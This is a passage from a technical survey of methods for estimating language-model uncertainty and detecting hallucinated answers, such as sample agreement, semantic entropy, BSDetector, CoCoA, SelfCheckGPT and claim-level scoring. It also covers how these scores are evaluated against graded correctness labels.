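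Bhattacharjya and colleagues use Bayes' rule to convert agreement into the chance that an answer is right. They use questions with known answers to estimate how similar the samples are to right answers and to wrong ones, then treat each similarity as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose half of all answers are right, and a sample agrees with a right answer 80% of the time and with a wrong one 40% of the time. If eight of ten samples agree with an answer, the formula gives it a 97% chance of being right. If all ten agree, it gives 99.9%.

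The second figure implies far too much confidence, because a model that strongly favors a wrong answer will give it in almost every sample. The calculation treats the samples as independent once we know whether the answer is right, so only about one wrong answer in 10,000 would get unanimous agreement. It is safer to measure directly how often unanimous answers are right.

### Replacing the answer or only flagging it

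Replacing "Sydney." with Canberra, the best available answer, would lower the disagreement rate only from 0.7 to 0.4. If the seven samples that contradict "Sydney." had named seven different cities, no alternative would have had a lower rate, and the system could only have warned the user or withheld the answer.

Whether replacement helps in practice depends on the task. Vashurin and colleagues compared greedy answers with minimum-risk answers chosen from samples at temperature 1. The table gives accuracy for GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For the other two datasets, it gives AlignScore, a model-based measure of how well an answer matches the gold answer. Each cell lists the greedy answer's score first, then the minimum-risk answer's score.

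| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Falcon 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.686 / 0.699 | 0.743 / 0.739 | 0.557 / 0.559 |
| CoQA | 0.756 / 0.766 | 0.793 / 0.790 | 0.793 / 0.793 |
| MMLU | 0.570 / 0.469 | 0.632 / 0.612 | 0.715 / 0.699 |
| GSM8K | 0.548 / 0.346 | 0.382 / 0.259 | 0.776 / 0.419 |

Replacing the greedy answer with the minimum-risk answer made almost no difference on the two datasets with short free-form answers, but it cut accuracy on GSM8K by between a third and a half. One bad token can ruin a long calculation, and a random GSM8K sample at temperature 1 was right only 17% to 31% of the time. The minimum-risk answer was still more accurate than a random sample.

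This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that a vote among 40 sampled solutions beats the greedy solution on GSM8K by a wide margin. The comparison method probably explains the difference. Wang and colleagues compared only the final numbers, while Vashurin and colleagues used a general sentence-similarity model, whose scores may barely change when a digit changes. For reasoning problems, the system should therefore extract the final answers before comparing them.

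Tomov and colleagues got similar results on TriviaQA with newer models. With four Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models and 20 samples per question, the most frequent answer's error rate was within 0.002 of the greedy answer's. The greedy answer is usually the most frequent one, so cases like the Australian example are too rare to change the error rate much.

They found larger gains on questions with several right answers, where their method builds a new answer from every item that appears in at least half of the samples. For Gemma 3 4B, the average number of items wrongly included or left out fell from 0.93 to 0.73 per question. The gains were largest where the samples varied most. Some of this improvement probably comes from leaving out doubtful items. If one sample says that the Pacific borders the United States, another says the Atlantic and a third says the Indian Ocean, the combined answer is empty.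 The same model's F1 score, which balances missing and extra items, rose only from 0.556 to 0.576.

Chance also affects which answer appears most often. Over many batches of ten samples from the Australian model, Canberra would lead Sydney in 81% of batches, tie in 8% and trail in 11%. A narrow lead is therefore a poor reason to replace the greedy answer.

Replacing the greedy answer also makes the confidence score too high, because the system picks the new answer for its agreement with the same samples used to score it. If a model gives two answers with equal probability, the more frequent one among ten samples has an average share of 62%, although its true share is 50%. Leaving out the chosen answer's match with itself lowers the figure to 58%, which is still too high. Scoring the new answer on fresh samples removes the bias.

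Another idea is to show the model its own score and let it revise. In *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, Grace and Wang (2026) tried this with models that answer questions about recordings. Giving the models a numerical score lowered their accuracy by 10 to 12 percentage points, and asking them to reason first lowered it by up to 24. More capable models may do better, but this needs testing.

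Flagging the greedy answer is safer as a default than replacing it. Replacement is reasonable for short answers when clearly more samples share another meaning and replacement has improved accuracy on test questions with known answers. If the user is already reading the greedy answer while the model generates the samples, a warning is usually less confusing than a new answer.

### BSDetector

In 2023, Chen and Mueller published BSDetector, one of the first complete answer-level scores, named after the "bad and speculative answers" it is meant to catch. It combines the samples' agreement with the greedy answer and the model's assessment of its own answer.

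The agreement part of the score, observed consistency (O), is the average over the samples of the mixture described earlier, which is 0.8 times the two-way NLI similarity (one minus contradiction) plus 0.2 for an exact match. Suppose the NLI similarity is 0.05 for two different cities, 0.99 for two phrasings of the same city and 1 for identical strings. "Sydney." gets O = 0.33 and "Canberra." gets 0.53. The score for "Canberra." is reduced because only two samples match its wording exactly.

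The self-assessment S comes from two follow-up questions. The first asks whether the proposed answer is correct, and the second whether the model is really sure. "Correct" counts as 1, "I am not sure" as 0.5 and "incorrect" as 0. Chen and Mueller chose these options because the model nearly always gave itself more than 90 when they asked for a rating from 0 to 100. The final confidence is

C = 0.7 × O + 0.3 × S.

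If the model replies "not sure" and then "incorrect" about "Sydney.", S is 0.25 and C is 0.30.

Chen and Mueller added the self-assessment partly to catch wrong answers that the model repeats in every sample, but the weights limit its effect. When all samples are identical to the greedy answer, O is 1, so C is at least 0.7 even if the model calls its answer incorrect both times. That is higher than the 0.65 given to an answer with O = 0.5 that the model calls correct both times.

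The table gives their AUROC results for GPT-3.5 Turbo with five samples. The first column is plain greedy agreement based on contradiction.

| Dataset | Greedy agreement | Self-assessment | BSDetector, ordinary prompt for samples | Full BSDetector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.689 | 0.655 | 0.792 | 0.817 |
| Commonsense multiple choice | 0.583 | 0.506 | 0.665 | 0.769 |
| GSM8K mathematics | 0.660 | 0.831 | 0.837 | 0.951 |
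| SVAMP mathematics | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.882 | 0.927 |

The last two columns differ only in the prompt for the samples. The full method adds an instruction to explain step by step before giving each sampled answer, and leaves the prompt for the displayed answer unchanged. The added instruction raised AUROC on every dataset. On GSM8K it raised AUROC by 0.114, while doubling the number of samples to ten raised it by only 0.010.

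Samples generated in this way compare the displayed answer with more careful answers, rather than estimating how often the model would give it under the original prompt. This can be more useful for detecting errors. The self-assessment prompts also ask for an explanation, which may be why self-assessment worked well on mathematics and poorly elsewhere.

Chen and Mueller also used the score to choose among five candidate answers, which takes about ten times as much computation as generating a single answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 47.5% to 69.4% on GSM8K, but only from 73.5% to 76.0% on TriviaQA. Much of the GSM8K gain probably came from checking the candidates against answers with written-out reasoning.

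These results are mainly of historical interest because they come from models several generations old. Models' ability to judge their own answers may have changed a lot since then, so the weight of 0.3 needs retesting. The design of the consistency part carries over more easily to newer models.

### CoCoA

When token probabilities are available, they can replace the self-assessment. CoCoA, the method of Vashurin and colleagues, multiplies the answer's own uncertainty by its disagreement rate:

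U(g) = u(g) × (1/M) Σ_i (1 − s(g, y_i)).

By default, u(g) is −log p(g), where p(g) is the probability of the exact string. In the Australian example, the string probabilities are 0.3 for "Sydney." and 0.2 for "Canberra."

| Answer | −log p | Disagreement rate | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney." | 1.20 | 0.7 | 0.84 |
| "Canberra." | 1.61 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Higher values mean more uncertainty. "Sydney." has the higher string probability, but the disagreement rates outweigh this. Using 1 − p instead of −log p gives 0.49 and 0.32, in the same order.

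The order can change if a model has many ways to phrase an answer. Suppose Canberra still had 60% of the probability, but split over twelve phrasings with 0.05 each. Each phrasing would then score 3.00 × 0.4 = 1.20, worse than "Sydney." The product therefore brings back some of the sensitivity to wording that comparing meanings was supposed to remove. One variant that Vashurin and colleagues tested divides −log p by the number of tokens, which helps with long answers but not with this problem.

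Multiplication also makes the score zero whenever all samples fully agree with the answer, however low the answer's string probability. CoCoA therefore can't flag a wrong answer that every sample repeats in full. With graded similarities, which rarely reach exactly 1, the string probability can still change the score slightly.

Vashurin and colleagues also tried adding the two factors instead of multiplying them, but this usually worked less well, probably because the factors are on different scales. The disagreement rate is never above 1, while −log p has no upper limit and can be 20 or more for a long answer, so it dominates the sum. A weighted sum could correct this, but someone would have to choose the weight. Vashurin and colleagues make the same criticism of BSDetector.

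Most of their experiments measure similarity with a model trained to rate how close two sentences are in meaning, rather than with NLI. The choice makes little difference for question answering. With Mistral 7B, NLI did slightly better than the sentence-similarity model on TriviaQA (0.677 against 0.671) and CoQA (0.403 against 0.381). It did much worse on translation.

These numbers are prediction-rejection ratios (PRR), which measure how much of the possible gain in answer quality a score achieves when the system rejects the least certain answers. Random rejection gives 0 and ideal rejection gives 1. Vashurin and colleagues calculate the ratio for rejection rates of up to 50%.

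An appendix contains the most useful experiment for choosing between answer-level and question-level scores. It keeps −log p for the greedy answer but replaces that answer's disagreement rate with the average disagreement rate over all pairs of samples, as in U_deg. Each cell below gives the PRR with all pairs first, then the PRR with the greedy answer's own rate.

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Falcon 3 7B |
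|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.589 / 0.597 | 0.668 / 0.670 | 0.678 / 0.684 |
| CoQA | 0.333 / 0.349 | 0.357 / 0.383 | 0.388 / 0.396 |
| MMLU | 0.488 / 0.485 | 0.467 / 0.466 | 0.533 / 0.529 |
| GSM8K | 0.354 / 0.372 | 0.505 / 0.517 | 0.404 / 0.436 |

The greedy answer's own rate did better in 18 of 21 cases, counting two translation datasets and one summarisation dataset. The gains were between 0.002 and 0.032, and all three exceptions were on MMLU. Vashurin and colleagues did not calculate error bars, so the consistent direction is better evidence than the size of any single gain.

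The gains are probably small because the greedy answer usually belongs to the largest group of samples. When it does, greedy agreement generally falls as the spread of the samples grows, so the two scores rank most questions similarly. Both versions also include the greedy answer's string probability, so the answer-level rate adds less.

A variant called CoCoA Light avoids sampling when the system is in use. Instead, a small network predicts the disagreement rate from the language model's internal activations as it writes the greedy answer. The network is trained on disagreement rates calculated from samples for a set of questions, so it needs no gold answers. On average, the variant lost at most 0.02 PRR on question answering, but it requires access to the model's internals.

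Vashurin and colleagues also describe semantic density, a related score by Qiu and Miikkulainen. It measures how closely the model's other possible answers cluster around the displayed answer in a space of meanings.

### A direct comparison on audio questions

Grace and Wang compared semantic entropy and greedy agreement under identical conditions. They tested four open models on questions about speech, music and other sounds, taken from four multiple-choice benchmarks with the options removed. Each model generated a greedy answer and ten samples per question. They used DeBERTa to compare the answers by strict bidirectional entailment, with the question included. Another language model marked the greedy answer correct if it conveyed at least as much information as the reference answer.

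Mean AUROC over the 16 combinations of model and benchmark was 0.697 for semantic entropy and 0.693 for greedy agreement. Entropy did better in ten combinations and greedy agreement in five, with one tie. Entropy's largest lead was 0.042, and greedy agreement's was 0.028. These results don't show that either method is generally better.

Entropy predicts whether the displayed answer is right as well as greedy agreement does, even though it is computed without that answer. One possible reason is that yes-or-no verdicts on ten samples allow only 11 values of greedy agreement, compared with about 40 for entropy, so many questions tie on greedy agreement. Graded similarities would break most of these ties, but Grace and Wang did not test them.

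A third score, the highest token entropy in the greedy answer, did equally well without any sampling, with a mean AUROC of 0.694. It measures how spread out the token probabilities were at the model's least certain step. When token probabilities are available, this kind of score is therefore worth trying before generating ten extra answers. However, the models were right only 37% of the time on average, and the result may not carry over to text questions that a model mostly gets right.

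### Choosing between the two kinds of score

A question-level score suits decisions about the question, such as whether to pass it to a stronger model or a person, or to ask the user what they meant. It is also the natural choice when the system displays a random sample.

An answer-level score is useful for judging a single displayed answer or choosing between candidates. It can also measure how far the samples support an answer the model didn't write, such as one from another model or one that a person has edited.

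Together, the two scores can distinguish cases that neither can alone. The table shows four ways ten samples might relate to the greedy answer.

| Samples agreeing with the greedy answer | The other samples | Greedy agreement | Semantic entropy | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | One different answer | 0.9 | 0.33 | Show the greedy answer |
| 1 | Nine share another answer | 0.1 | 0.33 | Flag it, or show the other answer |
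| 3 | Seven share another answer | 0.3 | 0.61 | Flag it, or show the other answer |
| 3 | Seven different answers | 0.3 | 1.97 | Withhold the answer |

The first two rows have the same entropy, but many samples agree with the greedy answer in one and almost none do in the other. The last two rows have the same greedy agreement, but only one has a good alternative.

Calculating both greedy agreement and entropy takes little extra computation. Once the samples are in groups, the greedy answer only has to be compared with one member of each group, which means at most three comparisons in the Australian example. Greedy agreement alone is a sensible starting point for a system that always shows the greedy answer and only needs to know when to warn the user. It takes less computation and is easier to explain, and the evidence gives no clear reason to prefer entropy.

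## Long answers: scoring sentences and claims

Comparing whole answers works when they are one sentence long, but not when they are a paragraph. The usual solution is to split the displayed answer into sentences or single claims and check each one against the samples. In a broad comparison from 2026, the simplest claim-level method, which measures how strongly each sample entails each claim, did about as well as any more elaborate method.

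### Why whole paragraphs don't match

Suppose a user asks for a paragraph about Canberra. One answer describes who designed the city and when building began, while another covers its population and its parliament. Both may be correct, but neither entails the other, so they fall into different clusters, as two paragraphs of made-up facts would.

Graded similarity tends to have the opposite problem. In *LUQ*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that existing measures gave high similarity scores to all long answers to the same question, so the scores did little to distinguish reliable answers from unreliable ones.

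They tested this on biographies, using an automated grader that checks facts against Wikipedia. A good uncertainty score should have a correlation close to −1 with the share of correct facts. For GPT-3.5, the number of clusters had a correlation of only −0.12, while their sentence-by-sentence score reached −0.71. On three open models, semantic entropy over whole answers did better than the cluster count, with correlations of −0.51 to −0.59, but the sentence-by-sentence score reached −0.72 to −0.78.

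### SelfCheckGPT

The 2023 method of Manakul and colleagues keeps the samples whole and splits only the displayed passage. The NLI version works as follows.

1. Generate the main passage at temperature zero and split it into sentences.
2. Sample 20 more passages from the same prompt at temperature 1.
3. For each sentence, run the NLI model once per sampled passage, with the passage as premise and the sentence as hypothesis. The reverse direction is unnecessary, because a single sentence can't be expected to entail a whole passage.
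4. Ignore the neutral class and compute the probability of contradiction as exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c)), where z_e and z_c are the model's outputs for entailment and contradiction.
5. Average this over the 20 passages. A high average suggests that the sentence is false. The mean over all sentences gives a score for the passage.

For the test, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Annotators labelled 27% of the 1,908 sentences accurate, 33% partly wrong and 40% entirely wrong. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for finding sentences that are partly or entirely wrong, and for finding accurate ones. In each case, a random ranking would score the share of those sentences in the data. The last column gives the correlation between passage scores and human labels.

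| Method | False sentences | True sentences | Correlation for passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.730 | 0.270 | – |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 0.832 | 0.540 | 0.570 |
| Frequency of the sentence's rarest word in the samples | 0.856 | 0.585 | 0.647 |
| NLI | 0.925 | 0.661 | 0.741 |
| Prompted GPT-3.5 as judge | 0.934 | 0.671 | 0.783 |

The prompted judge answered yes or no to whether each sampled passage supported the sentence. With only four samples, its passage-level correlation was still 0.765. Even counting words worked better than using the model's token probabilities.

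Some of the 238 passages were completely invented, which made the task easier. When Manakul and colleagues excluded these passages and looked only for entirely wrong sentences, NLI scored 0.452 and the prompted judge 0.532, compared with 0.297 for a random ranking.

These results describe a model that got most sentences at least partly wrong, so they are now mainly of historical interest. In *SelfCheck-Eval*, Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues (2026) found that using GPT-4o as a newer judge on the same passages raised the score for recognising true sentences from 0.671 to 0.741, although the passage correlation stayed about the same.

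### Omission and contradiction

A sampled passage can fail to support a claim by contradicting it or by leaving it out. Omission is rarely a problem with short answers, because every sample has to address the question, but sampled paragraphs can mention different facts.

Suppose the greedy paragraph about Canberra makes the three claims in the table, and we check each claim against five samples. The invented NLI probabilities for entailment, neutral and contradiction, in that order, are 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 when a sample states the claim; 0.03, 0.95 and 0.02 when it omits the claim; and 0.01, 0.04 and 0.95 when it contradicts the claim. The last column divides entailment by the sum of entailment and contradiction, so it equals one minus the SelfCheckGPT score.

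| Claim | The five samples | Entailment | 1 − contradiction | Neutral ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is Australia's capital | All state it | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Walter Burley Griffin designed the city | One states it, four omit it | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Its national university opened in 1913 | One states it, four give other years | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

The entailment score is almost the same for the omitted claim about Griffin, which is true, and the contradicted claim about the university, which is false. One minus the contradiction score separates the two, but it is almost as high for the claim about Griffin as for a claim that every sample states.

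Ignoring the neutral class gives a score in between, but the score is unstable. When a sample omits a claim, the entailment and contradiction probabilities are both tiny, so a very small change in either can change their ratio a lot. If they were 0.02 and 0.03 instead of 0.03 and 0.02, the score for the Griffin claim would fall from 0.68 to 0.52.

Whether omission should count against a claim depends on why the samples omit it. They may leave out Griffin because a short paragraph can't include everything. But if the model had invented a prize for Griffin, most samples would probably omit that too, since the model would be unlikely to invent the same prize twice.

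The evidence favours treating omission as a warning. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared all three readings on claims from five models and two datasets in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*. Plain entailment had the highest AUROC in all ten combinations of model and dataset. Entailment scores averaged over the claims in each biography had a correlation of 0.56 to 0.73 with factual accuracy, compared with 0.36 to 0.56 for one minus contradiction. However, entailment also gives low scores to true but minor facts that the samples omit. A prompt that lists the topics to cover should reduce these harmless omissions.

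A refusal omits every claim. As with short answers, scoring by one minus the contradiction probability counts refusals as agreement. With the probabilities above, five refusals would give any claim a score of 0.98 by that measure and 0.03 by entailment probability.

### Asking questions about each claim

Another way to deal with omission is to ask the model directly about each fact, as Farquhar and colleagues did to apply semantic entropy to biographies.

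A simpler idea would be to regenerate each sentence several times from the text before it. They found that the new sentences often turned to a different subject, such as the person's family in one and profession in the next. The entropy is then high because the model could reasonably say many things at that point, even if it knows them all. Their procedure avoids this:

1. A language model lists the factual claims in the paragraph.
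2. For each claim, a language model reads the preceding text and writes three questions that the claim might answer. A second run of the same prompt brings the number to six.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible. It also sees the preceding text.
4. An NLI model groups the three answers together with the original claim, and the group sizes give a semantic entropy for the question.
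5. The average over the six questions is the score for the claim.

With four items per question, the entropy is zero if all agree, 0.56 if one differs from the other three, and 1.39 if all four differ. Including the original claim is important because, without it, three new answers that agreed with each other but contradicted the claim would have an entropy of zero.

The test set, FactualBio, contains short biographies that GPT-4 wrote about 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies averaged 442 characters and contained 150 claims in total. Farquhar and colleagues checked the claims by hand and judged 45 false.

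They compared semantic entropy with two methods that prompted GPT-4 to judge correctness directly. The simpler one gave it the preceding text and the claim and asked whether the claim was likely to be true. The other, adapted from P(True), gave it the newly generated answers, asked ten times whether the original answer was true, and used the share of "yes" replies as the score.

Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than both. It also left the most accurate set of claims when the system rejected only a few of the least certain ones. Once the system had rejected 20% of the claims (30 of 150), P(True) left a slightly more accurate set. Even a perfect score would leave 15 false claims among the remaining 120 at that point. In many applications it would make sense to reject more than 20%, so the change in ranking matters in practice. But with only 45 false claims from 21 biographies, a small difference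 in either direction may be due to chance.

### LUQ, single claims and graphs

LUQ, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, is closely related to SelfCheckGPT. Both compare each sentence with whole sampled answers and ignore the neutral class. Zhang and colleagues say they measure entailment rather than contradiction because answers that don't contradict each other may still be unrelated. However, without the neutral class, the entailment and contradiction probabilities add up to 1, so this choice makes no difference.

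LUQ mainly differs from SelfCheckGPT, which scores only the displayed answer, in that it scores every answer against all the others and averages the results into a question-level score. LUQ's linear correlation with the displayed answer's accuracy was stronger in all eight combinations of model and dataset, by 0.01 to 0.08, and its rank correlation was stronger in six. Averaging over more answers probably reduces noise, but it multiplies the number of comparisons and doesn't help locate the error.

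Zhang and colleagues also tried two variants, both of which did better than the original. LUQ-Atomic first breaks each answer into atomic facts, because one sentence can contain both true and false information. LUQ-Pair compares each sentence with the best-matching sentence in the other answer, because NLI models may struggle with long premises.

Jiang and colleagues introduced graph-based scores in 2024. A language model extracts the claims from all the answers and merges duplicates. The claims and answers form a network in which each claim has a link to every answer that entails it. The number of links a claim has measures its support among the answers. Other measures also use the rest of the network. Closeness centrality, for example, is high for a claim that is only a few links away from all other claims and answers.

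Bouchard and colleagues compared these approaches on 500 biographies and 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each generated one main answer and ten samples per question. A language model split the answers into claims and graded each claim against Wikipedia. The table shows AUROC averaged over the five models, using the best variant of each method for each model.

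| Unit and method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, against whole samples | 0.768 | 0.687 |
| Claim, graph | 0.773 | 0.685 |
| Claim, questions | 0.635 | 0.572 |
| Sentence, against whole samples | 0.687 | 0.617 |
| Sentence, against best-matching sentences | 0.645 | 0.615 |
| Sentence, questions | 0.670 | 0.586 |

The graph gives no clear advantage over checking each claim against the samples. Its lead of 0.005 could come entirely from having more variants to choose from. Matching sentences in pairs, which helped Zhang and colleagues, did not help here. Claims were easier to score than sentences, partly because a single wrong detail can make a long sentence false. Performance hardly improved beyond five samples.

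The poor results for questions come from a procedure that differs in important ways from the one used on FactualBio, where questions did better. Bouchard and colleagues asked one question per claim instead of six, and compared the new answers with each other, not with the claim. A claim would therefore look certain if the model gave the same answer every time, even if that answer differed from the claim. Their claims were also smaller, and they found many hard to turn into good questions. These results are a reason to avoid the version that uses less compute, but they don't refute the original procedure.

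A system can also use claim scores to remove doubtful claims and have a language model rewrite the answer from the rest. When Bouchard and colleagues dropped the lower-scoring half of the claims in biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. This discarded more than a third of the correct claims, so a user who needs a complete answer may prefer to have doubtful claims marked instead of removed.

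### Typical errors

Splitting can remove context that a claim needs. Suppose the paragraph says that Canberra's provisional Parliament House opened in 1927, and the extracted claim is "Parliament House opened in 1927." A sample that gives 1988, the year the present building opened, appears to contradict a true statement. Each claim should therefore name its subject and keep any qualification that affects whether it is true.

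Farquhar and colleagues report that poorly chosen questions were the main source of error in the biography procedure. Some questions miss the obvious point of a claim, and others have several good answers. Averaging can make these two problems look the same. If one question has the maximum entropy of 1.39 and the other five have zero, the claim's average score is 0.23. The claim could be true with one vague question, or it could contain a false date that only one question asks about. Looking at the highest entropy as well as the average would at least identify the claims that need a closer look.

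Refusals need their own rule here too. Three answers of "unknown" form one group, and with the original claim they give an entropy of only 0.56. Farquhar and colleagues set the entropy to its maximum if more than half of the answers contained "unknown", "unclear", "not available" or "not provided". Zhang and colleagues defined an adjusted version of their scores that gives refused questions an uncertainty of one and a factuality of zero. They calculated their correlations without this adjustment, which would have made LUQ look better by definition.

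A less obvious problem is that semantic entropy can be lower for a false claim that follows another false claim. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied long answers from four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and checked the claims by web search. A claim was more likely to be false after a false claim than after a true one, by a factor of 1.08 for the smallest model and 1.71 for the largest. False claims that directly followed another false claim had 28% to 34% lower semantic entropy than the first false claim in the run. These later claims were nearly four times as numerous as the first ones, so most of the false claims were harder to detect by their entropy.

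This is probably because the model builds on its earlier mistake. Once a biography has called a chemist a painter, later claims about exhibitions are fairly predictable. The procedure of Farquhar and colleagues may have this weakness, because it gives the model the preceding text with each question. Including only enough context to identify the subject might help. SelfCheckGPT may be less affected because it generates each sample without the earlier text, although Chakrabarti expects the same weakness there. Neither possibility has been tested directly yet. The entropy comparison also covers only false claims, so it doesn't show how many true claims have similarly low entropy.

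### Long answers with one conclusion

Some long answers lead to a single result, such as a number or a choice between options. For these, only the results need comparing, as with the GSM8K problems.

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) tested this on scientific and mathematical questions. Twelve instruction-tuned and reasoning models produced 685,000 responses, ten per prompt, to questions from seven datasets. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens for simple word problems to 2,403 for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Reasoning models averaged 4,194 tokens on GPQA.

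For calculations, a follow-up prompt extracted the final number. For multiple choice, the models considered each option in a separate prompt and decided whether it was correct. The confidence in a response was the share of responses to the same prompt that reached the same conclusion. Müller and colleagues compared this with three other scores:

- Stated confidence, for which the model estimated the probability that its answer was correct. Most models nearly always gave a high number.
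- P(True), here the token probability that the model assigned to "true" when judging its answer. Many models were close to 1 whether or not the answer was right.
- Claim-conditioned probability, which uses NLI to estimate a confidence for each token and multiplies the results. Long answers drive the product towards zero. A thousand tokens with a confidence of 0.99 each give 0.00004.

Only agreement on the final answer was well calibrated, and this held across model families and types of question. The result is encouraging for technical questions with a definite answer but less informative about essays or biographies, because comparing numbers or yes-or-no verdicts is much easier than comparing paragraphs. Agreement on the conclusion also doesn't show that the reasoning is sound, since two responses can reach the same number by different methods, one of them wrong.

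Müller and colleagues left out claim-level methods. In their trials, extraction often produced tens or hundreds of trivial or irrelevant claims per answer, each of which needed its own check.

Comparing entire solutions works badly on mathematics. Muhammed and colleagues applied SelfCheckGPT to GPT-4o's solutions to 998 problems from the AIME, an American competition for school students, without first extracting the final answers. Only 137 solutions were correct. The NLI version scored 0.175 for recognising correct solutions and 0.876 for finding wrong ones, barely above the 0.137 and 0.863 expected from a random ranking. These baselines suggest that the NLI version does neither task well, although Muhammed and colleagues conclude that such methods are good at detecting errors and are poor at confirming correct solutions.

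### The number of model calls

The table lists the number of calls for a paragraph with five sentences and 25 claims, roughly the number per answer that Bouchard and colleagues found. The counts assume ten samples of similar length and include generating the displayed paragraph.

| Method | Language model calls | NLI runs |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT with NLI | 11 | 50 |
| SelfCheckGPT with a prompted judge | 61 | 0 |
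| LUQ | 11 | 550 |
| Each claim against each sample | 12 | 250 |
| Each claim against every claim in each sample | 22 | 6,250 |
| Six questions per claim, three answers each | 502 | 900 to 1,800 |

The 502 calls consist of one for the paragraph, one to list the claims, 50 to write the questions and 450 to answer them. Each FactualBio biography was shorter, with about seven claims, and needed about 142 calls.

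The difference in computation is smaller than the number of calls suggests, because the answers to the questions are only a few words long. For a 150-word paragraph, ten samples contain 1,500 words, while 450 three-word answers contain 1,350. But the model has to reread the preceding text for every answer, unless the system can store and reuse that part of the computation.

Checking each claim against each sample needs only one more language model call than SelfCheckGPT with NLI, and its 250 NLI runs take little compute. Given its accuracy in the comparison by Bouchard and colleagues, this method is the best starting point for paragraphs of facts. The question procedure works better for a few important claims that the samples tend to omit.

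## Testing a score against correctness and choosing a threshold

Testing an uncertainty score requires several hundred questions with gold answers, a label of right or wrong for each displayed answer, and a measure of how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. The labels need the most care, because systematic grading errors can make a useless score look informative. The best threshold then depends mainly on how harmful a wrong answer would be.

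### Labelling the answers

The answer to grade is the exact text the user sees, which here is the greedy answer. Random samples are usually less accurate, as Vashurin and colleagues found on GSM8K, so grading one instead would understate the accuracy and lead to the wrong threshold.

The grading method that takes the least computation is measuring word overlap with the gold answer. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, divides its length by the number of words in each text, and takes the harmonic mean of the two fractions. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L was above 0.3. The F1 score that comes with the SQuAD dataset is similar but ignores word order and articles. For answers of a few words, Farquhar and colleagues required an F1 above 0.5.

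| Answer | Gold answer | ROUGE-L | F1 | Actually right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra." | "Canberra" | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| "The capital is Canberra." | "Canberra" | 0.40 | 0.50 | yes |
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | "Canberra" | 0.29 | 0.33 | yes |
| "5 October 1998" | "1 October 1998" | 0.67 | 0.67 | no |

Both rules reject the correct full sentence and accept the wrong date. The shorter sentence passes the ROUGE-L rule and narrowly fails the F1 rule. ROUGE-L recall alone (the share of the gold answer's words that appear in the answer) doesn't penalize length, but it would accept "Sydney, Melbourne or Canberra".

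Farquhar and colleagues graded sentence-length answers with GPT-4. It received the question, the gold answer and the proposed answer, and replied yes or no to whether the two answers meant the same in the context of the question. If a dataset listed several gold answers, matching any of them was enough. A grading prompt should state how to treat extra detail, since "1 October 1998" and "1998" don't strictly mean the same.

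Language model graders can be very accurate on short answers. In a hand check of 100 outputs in *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026), the model grader and the human disagreed only once, over a longer paraphrase. But human graders don't always agree with each other. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) had two people grade the same answers and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when two graders always agree. It was 0.88 on TriviaQA and 0.75 on deliberately ambiguous questions.

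Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation. Of these, 61 used an automatic grader, but only 14 of those 61 compared the grader with human judgement.

### Grading errors that favour one score

Random grading errors make all informative scores look worse, but on average they don't change which score is best. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) derive the effect on AUROC when each label is wrong with probability p:

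measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p.

If 10% of the correctness labels are wrong, a true AUROC of 0.92 is measured as 0.84, and a true AUROC of 0.69 as 0.65. The better score's AUROC falls further but remains higher. These figures hold when half of the answers are right, and the loss is larger when the numbers of right and wrong answers are unequal.

Marking errors are more harmful when they depend on something that also affects the score, because they can then change the order. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of answer length in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. Long answers have a low string probability, so a score based on that probability rates them as uncertain. Word overlap also tends to mark long answers wrong. The score then seems to predict wrong answers, but only because the score and the marking both depend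 on length.

Suppose a model gives 700 right and 300 wrong answers, and half of each are long. Length is unrelated to correctness here, so it has an AUROC of 0.5 as an uncertainty score. If the grader then wrongly rejects 100 of the long right answers, the AUROC of length rises to 0.60.

Santilli and colleagues found this pattern in tests with four models, four datasets and seven grading methods. Counting the tokens or characters in an answer was competitive with real uncertainty scores when the grader used word overlap or embeddings, but ranked last when the grader was a language model. Language model graders also agreed best with human labels on 450 answers.

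Grading errors can also make scores based on agreement between samples look better than they are. Suppose the same model compares the samples and grades the greedy answer, and it treats "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers. It will then find disagreement among the samples and mark a correct greedy answer wrong, so the score will appear to have predicted a real error. Using a different model for grading makes such shared mistakes less likely.

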